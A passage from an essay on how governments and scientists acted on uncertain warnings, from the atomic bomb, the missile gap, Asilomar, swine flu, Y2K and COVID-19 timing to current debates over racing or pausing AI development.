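Meanwhile the project's purpose had changed. In 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words.

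The Allies were not racing Japan to build an atomic bomb. According to Houghton, American intelligence thought Japan lacked the raw materials, industry and physicists needed to build one. The original argument, that the Allies needed a bomb to deter an enemy's bomb, therefore didn't apply to Japan. Ending the war sooner may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a different reason and needed its own comparison with the alternatives, including not using the bomb on a city.

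### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at Compton's laboratory pressed for that comparison, including Szilard, who had helped start the effort six years earlier. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that fear of Germany had been the "compelling reason" for building the weapon so fast. They proposed showing it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it on Japan.

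The Franck Report argued for holding back the bomb whether or not international control was achievable. If it was, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If it wasn't, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, so the United States should delay that demonstration and extend its lead. The report estimated that building a substantial stockpile would take another five or six years.

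The Franck Report also answered the objection that taxpayers had spent too much on the bomb to leave it unused. It replied that the United States had large stocks of poison gas, and polls showed that the public didn't want to use the gas even to shorten the war.

Franck and colleagues admitted that delay could backfire, because Congress might refuse to pay for further work without a demonstration and leaks might start the race anyway. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, which seriously weakened the case for secrecy, but Franck and colleagues did not know this.

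In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, a panel of senior scientists that included Compton told the government that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The panel leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve the prospects for peace, while Franck's group expected it to ruin them, and neither could test its forecast. Stimson and his advisers sided with the panel, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 200,000 people according to Letters of Note.

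Using the bomb was the one step since 1939 that nobody could undo. The government could have closed the laboratories or, as Franck and colleagues suggested, turned the plants over to producing power. Keeping a finished bomb in reserve would have let the government decide later, but it would have meant accepting whatever losses the war caused in the meantime. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered a sentence that Army censors had inked out of the scientists' report. In it, the scientists apparently feared that an early, unannounced attack would make other countries see America as "a nascent Germany".

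Franck's group forecast the timing of the arms race better than the intelligence services did. The group thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, when the consensus in Washington was that 1953 was the earliest probable date. Houghton blames a neglected intelligence effort whose analysts relied mainly on speculation. Anyone who had concluded from the German case that secret rivals are usually behind would also have underestimated the Soviet Union.

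### An estimate of 500 missiles

After 1949, American officials had good reason not to underrate Soviet engineers again. In August 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach any part of the globe. In October, a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

The following month a committee of outside experts under the lawyer Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground by 1959. The Gaither Report called for more missiles and for a national programme of fallout shelters costing about $25 billion. Its main conclusions soon leaked to the press.

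In December American intelligence produced its own estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The estimated numbers shrank with nearly every revision. They appear in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file built around a secret review that the analyst Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Expected by | Other views at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
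| December 1957 | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Already in place | Air Force about 50 |

The analysts knew a lot about the missile itself because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were making. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, wrote in a draft briefing note in February 1961 that the evidence on production was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the missile was the one threat the country could not answer. Military planners then had to treat the numbers as a forecast, although the evidence couldn't support them.

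To fill the gap in their evidence, the analysts asked what the Soviets could build and how much they would want it. They expected a large, steady build-up. Even good news, such as Khrushchev's cuts to the army, could seem to confirm this forecast. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an observer could read the cuts as clearing the way for an all-out missile drive.

Stoertz writes that the analysts refused to treat the lack of firm evidence of missile sites as evidence that there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany, but the CIA had a better excuse because it could not effectively monitor the vast areas where missiles might be. Its search was therefore closer to the 20% case than the 95% one.

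### What the photographs showed

The correction came from satellite photographs. The United States recovered the first film from its CORONA spy satellites in August 1960, and by the following summer they had photographed much of the Soviet Union. The September 1961 estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers. Censors removed most references to its sources, but *Proyecto Corona*, a collection of documents on the satellites, lists the estimate among its contents. Gresham, in a popular history, adds that some of the information came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

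The analysts now had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They found five confirmed or possible missile complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. Many suspected sites were empty. Even the estimate of 10–25 turned out to be somewhat high.

From the same evidence, the analysts counted 250–300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. This was close to their earlier estimate, so they had been roughly right about the weapon the Soviets had decided to build in quantity.

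The estimate attributed the low ICBM count to a Soviet decision in about 1958. The first missile was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders built only a few and worked on a smaller successor. The Air Force disagreed, putting the current force at about 50 missiles. It expected 250 by mid-1963, while the estimate forecast 75–125.

### The missiles America built anyway

In March 1961, before the count, President Kennedy had asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Gresham writes that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to match the Soviet force but had to rely on inflated estimates of its size. The commander of America's bombers was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times what the country eventually built.

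After the September estimate, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned American force was now too large and might provoke the Soviets into building more. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, his argument had limited effect. At a meeting in November, officials settled on 1,200 ICBMs.

That number is hard to derive from the new estimate. The analysts thought the Soviets could add at most 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Three years at that rate, added to their highest figure of 125 for mid-1963, gives 575 by mid-1966, less than half the American plan. Planners had a reason to want more missiles than the Soviets even if the Soviets weren't ahead, since a surprise attack would destroy some American missiles before anyone could launch them.

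Congress could have cut the missile programme at any point, so in principle it was far easier to reverse than the bombing of a city, but its effect on the Soviets was harder to undo. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles, which he had in large numbers, to Cuba, and historians often cite the American advantage in ICBMs as one of his motives.

### Honest error, interest or votes

Stoertz presents the missile gap largely as an honest mistake by people with too little evidence. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, shared its evidence with the other agencies and invited them to dissent. His account deserves some caution because he had edited Kent's note in 1961 and was writing for the agency that made the error, to help its director brief a new administration.

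Other historians give more weight to institutional interests. Another account on Weapons and Warfare says some of the fear was genuine but describes the gap as part of an American habit of overestimating Soviet power, usually for political and institutional reasons as well. The spread of the estimates supports this. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that the Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, had expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had expected 200.

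Institutional self-interest explains why the estimates differed better than it explains why they were too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate of 150 for mid-1961 was 6 to 15 times the September count. The Army and Navy had good reason to estimate low, but their figure of 50 was still at least twice the count.

Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Christopher Preble argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that Kennedy gained politically from a myth, but Kennedy didn't invent it. Although the estimates were secret, Eisenhower's defenders and critics both used their broad conclusions in public, and the official forecast of 140–200 missiles hardly changed before the election. A candidate who repeated it was exploiting an error that the government's own experts still believed, and he had little reason to question it.

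The best defence of the alarm is that hedging against a Soviet lead was prudent even if the lead was unlikely. American bombers sat on unprotected airfields, and the analysts thought a probable Soviet force could threaten them in 1961, until the United States had missiles in hardened sites. Keeping bombers ready to take off and putting missiles underground would help against 200 Soviet ICBMs and still help somewhat against 20. The defence is convincing for measures like these, but much less so for a plan to match the Soviets missile for missile, because the right size of such a force depends on the estimate that was in doubt.

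Even a real gap would not have meant that an attack was coming. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that replaced the 1957 forecast, the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union didn't intend to start a general war and wasn't preparing for one on any particular date. The public, which worried that 1961 would be the year of greatest danger, had no access to that judgement.

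### Secrecy and momentum

In both cases, the alarm was near its height when the rival decided against a large programme, the Germans in 1942 and the Soviets in about 1958. Each had looked at a first version of the weapon and found it too expensive or too clumsy. The timing was partly bad luck. American forecasters could estimate what each rival was able to build, but secrecy kept them from learning of its decision until soldiers reached Strasbourg or satellites brought back film. Khrushchev added to the alarm by boasting about missiles he didn't have.

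The evidence changed the forecasts much faster than it changed the programmes, partly because of who received it. Goudsmit reported to Groves, whose job was to finish the bomb, and the Air Force went on disputing a count that weakened its case for missiles. By then both programmes had also acquired other purposes, such as defeating Japan or surviving a surprise attack, which their supporters could cite instead.

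Neither government seems to have said beforehand what it would have to learn about its rival to slow down or stop. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI could at least say this before the work starts, when fewer careers and budgets depend on the answer.

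## Warnings of technical and biological hazards

In July 1974 a committee of eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to stop certain experiments, and said from the start what would end the pause. Two years later, American health officials set out to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza without deciding what would change their minds. Many people now regret the haste of that programme. A British public inquiry has condemned the delay in responding to COVID-19 in early 2020. People still disagree about the money companies and governments spent repairing computers before the year 2000.

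These cases are not a fair sample, because a warning becomes famous when it leads to a disaster or a scandal, or when it makes a good lesson. An essayist in The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalls swine flu as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains government officials. Officials must have handled many other warnings, well or badly, that nobody teaches, so counting famous cases can't show how often haste is a mistake. It is more useful to ask why acting early, or late, did little harm in one case and serious harm in another.

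### The biologists' pause

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching "sticky" ends, and join pieces from different species. They had put frog DNA into a common gut bacterium, *E. coli*, which copied it along with its own. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals into the same bacterium. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape, infect laboratory workers and give them cancer.

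In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and made some progress on the open questions. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed the pause. Time could find no similar self-restraint since 1939, when a few physicists, including Szilard, asked colleagues not to publish atomic research that might help Germany.

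In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment with recombinant DNA should include containment, and that it should be stronger the riskier the experiment seemed. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as using bacteria too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. The executive committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that May, and most of the work resumed.

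In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines modelled on the Asilomar agreement. It began to relax them in 1978, after further research made the feared accidents look less likely, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The pause was easy to reverse because it did little more than delay biologists' work. They kept their bacteria, equipment and skills, and could do other experiments in the meantime. No industry yet depended on the technique. The pause on the riskiest work lasted about seven months, and because everybody observed it, nobody fell behind a rival by complying. An escaped organism, by contrast, might have multiplied beyond anyone's control.

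The condition for ending the pause also helped. Berg and his colleagues asked for an evaluation of the hazards, which scientists could deliver in months. If they had asked for proof that the experiments were safe, the pause might never have ended, because that proof would have required doing some of the experiments. Containment let researchers collect the missing evidence at lower risk and later relax the rules step by step.

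Critics object that the discussion was narrow. The organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, although both worried the public more. Critics also object that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial.

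One city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did arrange an outside review. In the summer of 1976, its council halted the riskier research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a panel of residents spent several months studying whether it should continue. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This suggests that the scientists' safety rules weren't grossly lax, but it doesn't address the complaint that the scientists left some subjects out.

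James Watson, who signed the letter, later decided the alarm had been a mistake. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to a recombinant organism that escaped from a laboratory. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and it was worth losing seven months to find out more. The case offers less support for pausing an industry that employs thousands of people and has borrowed heavily to expand, because a pause there would destroy jobs and investment as well as delay work.

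### Fort Dix and the egg supply

In January and February 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Most cases were mild, with one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, and investigators found no spread beyond the base. But the virus clearly passed from person to person, and people under about 50 had no antibodies to it.

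A later health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to reconstruct what happened next. They interviewed most of the people involved for *The Swine Flu Affair*. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* describes a meeting on 10 March of the committee that advised the government on immunisation. Most of the experts there privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They never compared their figures, because they thought of them as personal guesses and not as science. One member, Reuel Stallones, summed up the mood: "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice."

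Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs. Without the roosters, they could not have resumed production for several months. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), therefore had about two weeks to get a decision. In a nine-page memorandum, he called the situation "go or no go" and proposed buying vaccine for 213 million people and immunising them within three months. President Ford agreed, and announced the plan with the country's two most famous vaccine scientists, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, beside him.

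In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer had combined two decisions he could have kept separate. The egg supply set a tight deadline for making the vaccine but not for injecting it. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March, prepared the clinics, and put off the decision to vaccinate everyone until it knew more. Sencer might also have named a trigger everybody could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

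The government could prepare by buying the vaccine and storing it, without yet committing to injections, which can't be undone. By tying the decision on injections to the egg deadline, Sencer gave himself, the health secretary and the president two weeks to consider a step that didn't have to begin for months.

One committee member had come close to this point. Russell Alexander, who taught public health in Washington state, asked when the government should stop preparing to immunise everybody and start stockpiling instead, given how the disease and the preparations were progressing. A reporter who was present remembered that he asked seriously and that nobody answered. Alexander was a mild man, and other members hardly remembered the question.

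### What happened to the programme

The manufacturers refused to release any vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. In August a mysterious illness killed members of the American Legion who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. It later proved to be a new disease, Legionnaires' disease, but Congress had by then passed the manufacturers' protection in a week. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the demand itself made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. (Donald Millar ran the programme for Sencer.)

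Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Normally about two people in 100,000 develop it each year, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase in 1976 at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 450 cases. Later research on flu vaccines has mostly found a far smaller risk or none.

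The government suspended the programme on 16 December. The virus had still shown no sign of spreading, and it never came back. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

A risk of one in 100,000 looked intolerable because the vaccine was protecting people against a disease that nobody had. Sencer and Millar point out that the same risk would have looked trivial during a pandemic.

### Whether a stockpile would have been fast enough

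The day before the committee met, Sencer's staff considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected the idea. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, but flu makes people ill within days of infection. Aeroplanes could carry the virus across the country before clinics had finished vaccinating people in the first city.

The programme's record gives this argument some support. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate vaccinating 213 million would have taken about 47 weeks, longer than a flu season. But many people stayed away, and some states were barely prepared, because there was no epidemic to worry about. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the disease had reappeared and they had the supplies, but nobody tested either claim.

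The acceptable delay from stockpiling the vaccine, rather than giving it immediately, depended on the chance of a pandemic. Had officials known the Guillain-Barré figure in advance, they could have calculated that vaccinating 213 million people would cause about 2,100 extra cases. In a pandemic most people would want the vaccine anyway, so those cases count against early vaccination mainly if the pandemic never comes. With a 10% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating everybody beforehand would cause about 1,900 needless cases on average. To make up for them, early vaccination would have to prevent at least 19,000 more equally serious illnesses in a pandemic than vaccinating from the stockpile would. That figure would be about 8,500 if the chance of a pandemic were 20%, and about 104,000 if it were 2%.

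A few weeks' delay could easily cause more deaths than that in a repeat of 1918, when the virus killed at least 450,000 Americans according to Sencer's memorandum, though it might not in a mild pandemic. The best course therefore depended on how likely a pandemic was and how bad it would be, and the experts had not shared their guesses about how likely it was. No one could have accounted for Guillain-Barré syndrome in March, but anyone planning 200 million injections could expect some rare side effect.

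Time would have helped too, because by October, when the injections began, eight months had passed without a second outbreak. That should have lowered everyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic somewhat, though not to zero. Sencer and Millar recall that in 1918 several months separated the first outbreak at an army base from the deadly wave. Officials did review the programme in June and July, but they had never written down their assumptions about egg yields, doses per person or the speed of the disease. Ford's advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown", which was as true in August as in March and so gave him no reason to reconsider.

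Sencer and Millar still defend the programme. They argue that public health leaders should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was small compared with the possible cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for buying the vaccine but a much weaker one for giving it to people, because the vaccinations injured some of them and made the public trust health officials less.

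Their account needs some care because they are defending their own work. They write that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that someone in the health secretary's office brought it up. But the memorandum, as quoted in *Sencer Decides*, mentions the deaths of 1918 in its second numbered fact. They also describe Alexander, without naming him, as the member who wanted the vaccine "stockpiled, not given", when he had asked what evidence should decide between the two.

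The officials also had a personal reason to prefer injections. One of them imagined the public learning, after a deadly pandemic, that the government had made the vaccine and then put it in a refrigerator. CDC staff also foresaw that if no pandemic came, people would accuse the agency of wasting money and crying wolf. But an official who expects blame either way would usually rather be blamed for overspending than for letting people die. A trigger announced in advance would have given the officials some protection, because they could have shown that they were following a plan.

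### The computers that expected 1900

Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored only the last two digits of the year, because memory was expensive. On 1 January 2000 they might treat "00" as 1900 and get people's ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. This deadline was exact and nobody could postpone it, unlike the dates campaigners have given for the climate.

The year 2000 computer bug was a real fault. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers could also test for the fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing what broke, but few worrying forecasts have been so easy to check.

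By the usual estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent roughly $300 billion on repairs for the Year 2000 computer bug, more than a third of it in the United States. Very little then went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May 2000.

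Some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked, and others that experts had exaggerated the danger. A quiet January 2000 was almost equally likely under either view. Suppose someone thinks the danger was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and believes that if it was serious, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing major failures. A quiet January should lower their probability that the danger was serious only from 50% to about 49%.

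Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Year 2000 computer bug, and they also had few problems. Many American schools and small businesses had made few repairs and mostly carried on as usual. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending was therefore unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever failed.

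If a serious danger had only a 20% chance of passing quietly in a country that did little, a quiet January there would lower the probability of serious danger from 50% to 17%, which would be strong evidence for the sceptics. But those countries differed from the United States in more than their lack of repairs. Some depended less on computers, or had fewer old programs that only their own staff understood. They could also install corrected software that American and British customers had already paid to develop. If these advantages gave them a 70% chance of a quiet January even with a serious danger, the probability would fall only to 41%.

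The comparison is more persuasive against the last part of the spending than against all of it. A bank that repaired the program for its customers' accounts probably got good value, while a company that replaced every desktop computer to be safe probably didn't. Quiggin's advice also suits some systems better than others. A school can go back to a paper register for a week, but a bank whose staff could repair one faulty program a month would be in trouble if a hundred failed on the same morning, and every other bank might want to hire the same programmers.

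This difficulty arises in judging any successful prevention, because preventing the harm also removes the evidence that the work was needed. The best remedy is to collect evidence beforehand. An organisation that recorded how its unrepaired systems behaved when testers moved the clock forward could later show which repairs had mattered. Most of the public argument relied on national totals instead of such records.

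### Cases that nearly quadrupled every week

In early 2020 COVID-19 cases multiplied as Ebola cases had in 2014, but much faster. Planetizen reported that Jeffrey Shaman, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, compared the growth to lilies that double every day and cover a whole pond on day 30. On day 25 the lilies would cover about 3% of the pond, and its owner could reasonably think there was plenty of time.

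The same arithmetic applied in England, where each week of delay led to many more COVID-19 cases. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled what would have happened if the government had introduced social distancing and lockdown earlier. Confirmed cases up to 1 June would have been 74% lower with a start one week earlier and 93% lower with a start two weeks earlier. These results are what we would expect if cases almost quadrupled each week, which means doubling about every three and a half days. At that rate, acting a week earlier leaves about a quarter as many cases, and acting two weeks earlier leaves about a quarter of that.

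Officials were also looking at old figures. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) assumed an average of nine days between a person becoming contagious and testing positive. If the delay was similar in England, the true number of infections would have grown nearly sixfold by the time a day's cases were confirmed.

Waiting for better information offered little benefit under these conditions. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that an epidemic this fast leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before somebody has to decide. In the dam example, the town could wait because its survey would probably finish before the dam failed. Here the epidemic was already spreading, and slowing it was the quickest way to get time for research.

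Pei and colleagues fitted their model to reported infections and deaths in more than 3,000 American counties, using data on people's movements to estimate how the virus travelled between them. They then reran the model with every change in its spread moved one or two weeks earlier. In the version they posted in May 2020, they estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54% of those reported (likely range 44–64%), and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%.

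In another modelled scenario, local officials relaxed their measures too far. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks, which made the relaxation look safe, and then rose steeply. If officials took three weeks to respond instead of two, about 32,000 more people died by July.

### What the models leave out

Pei and colleagues didn't separate the effects of closing schools, banning large gatherings and people deciding to stay at home. The 35,000 is therefore not the number of people a particular order would have saved, and a mayor could not have used it to decide which measure to bring forward. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health criticised this lack of separation in the early version of the paper, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, and thought the results applied mainly to crowded cities.

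People might also not have behaved the same way a week earlier. By mid-March they had seen hospitals overwhelmed in northern Italy, and many were frightened enough to stay at home without an order. In *What Explains Temporal and Geographic Variation in the Early US Coronavirus Pandemic?*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effect of orders from that of voluntary caution by comparing places that issued orders at different times. If much of the change was voluntary, an order on 8 March might have achieved less than the same order on 15 March. Pei and colleagues call their assumptions idealised and note that officials also faced uncertainty, economic worries and slow procedures.

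Other studies mostly agree that timing mattered but disagree about how much. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* modelled Germany and found that moving social distancing by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*, an Italian study, estimated that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 44% of deaths up to 3 May. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found a smaller effect. Later orders delayed the peak by about a day on average, though regions that acted very late did clearly worse. This study measured the timing of the peak, not deaths, so it contradicts the other results less than it seems to.

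St Louis acted early by comparison, and its residents can see the benefit only in a model. Researchers at WashU Medicine estimated that a one-week delay would have led to 8,000 people in hospital and 1,300 deaths by mid-June, in a region with about 2,000 hospital beds. A resident who never saw a crowded ward could easily decide that the orders had been unnecessary. Adam reports in *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* that such figures are hard to establish with certainty. They are easier to check than the benefits of the computer repairs, because the virus spread in thousands of places that responded at different times.

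### How delay led to a lockdown

The chair of the public inquiry into Britain's response to Covid-19 called it "too little, too late" after hearing from 166 witnesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. The inquiry also found that if the government had introduced milder restrictions before 16 March 2020, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

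This last finding complicates the usual choice between caution and drastic action. Officials put off milder steps and so were left with one of the most drastic measures any British government has taken in peacetime. People who dislike drastic measures therefore had a reason to want milder ones sooner.

The inquiry does not treat speed as an excuse for poor planning. None of Britain's four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown when it began, and none had looked hard enough at what closing schools would do to children. Lifting an order, which a government can do in a day, does not give pupils back the months of school they missed. The governments could have done much of that planning in February, or years before, at very little cost.

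Delaying COVID-19 infections was worth more than anyone knew at the time, because vaccines arrived within a year. People who avoided the virus in 2020 could have some protection when exposed to it in 2021. In *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that behaviour changes and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives, compared with a pandemic in which nobody developed a vaccine. They add that the public stayed cautious far longer than experts had expected from earlier influenza pandemics.

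Acting earlier is not always better, though. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers a strict measure that people can tolerate only once and for a limited time. If the aim is to minimize total infections, the measure should start close to the epidemic's peak, because an early one leaves most people vulnerable when it ends. It should start earlier to keep hospitals from overflowing, and earlier still to gain time for a vaccine. Officials therefore had good reason to act at once if they expected a vaccine soon. Without that prospect, they had to weigh reducing total infections against protecting hospitals.

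The four cases differ in what was uncertain and in which mistakes people could correct.

| Case | Certainty of the date | What people could undo | Speed of learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | No date, since any risky experiment might cause an accident | The pause, at any time, but perhaps not the escape of an organism | Months to agree on containment, then years of contained research | A pause of about seven months, rules that officials later relaxed, and no known outbreak |
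| Swine flu, 1976 | A firm deadline for the eggs, but none for the pandemic | The decision to vaccinate, until the injections began | Eight months without spread before the first injections, but no agreed way to use that evidence | About 45 million people vaccinated, roughly 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and no pandemic |
| Year 2000 computer failures | Exact | Most failures, given time and enough programmers, but not the spending | Fast, because programmers could set clocks forward | Few serious failures, and a lasting dispute over how much of the work was necessary |
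| COVID-19, early 2020 | Unknown in January, a matter of weeks by March | The orders, but not the deaths or the lost schooling | Slower than the disease, with case counts about nine days behind | Many deaths that earlier action would probably have prevented, though only models can say how many |

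## Urgency in AI policy, and commitments that can be revised

Nobody can yet fill in such a table for AI. The date of any radical change is uncertain, and people disagree about what could be undone and are still learning how dangerous the technology is as companies improve it. Some people have used forecasts of near-term change to argue for developing AI faster, and others to argue for slowing down or regulating at once. Still others reply that such uncertain forecasts are a reason to collect evidence first.

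### A second Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that projected recent growth in computing power and software efficiency a few years ahead. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would exist by 2027. He expected AGI to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into about a year, giving whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage.

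Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their work against Chinese spies, and he expected the American government to take over the effort in some form by 2027 or 2028. He also had a cautious reason to hurry, which was that a country with a long enough lead could spend part of it on safety. (He had an interest in the forecast too, since he had founded an investment firm that bets on AGI.)

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first, and asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that China's government was racing towards AGI. Compton had even less evidence about Germany in 1942, but the United States was then at war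 with Germany.

The commission also left out what would happen if China believed it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, but they argued against such a project because they expected a rival that feared permanent defeat to sabotage it.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about this kind of language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes dialogue between rivals harder. An actual race adds the risk of conflict, and a victory could concentrate power in very few hands. Competition with China may still be real, but their argument means that an official who calls for a race should count the rival's reaction among the drawbacks, which the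 commission did not do.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* names Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

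Researchers on the ethics of AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing. The letter also had a practical weakness, because nothing in particular had to happen during the six months. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had tied the end of their pause to an evaluation of the hazards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky said much the same about his own early years in the field. But the letter also asked for shared rules and outside experts to check them, and setting those up takes years and doesn't require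 strong models. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, helps make this point by comparing governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. Anyone who thinks institutions are that slow has a reason to start building them early.

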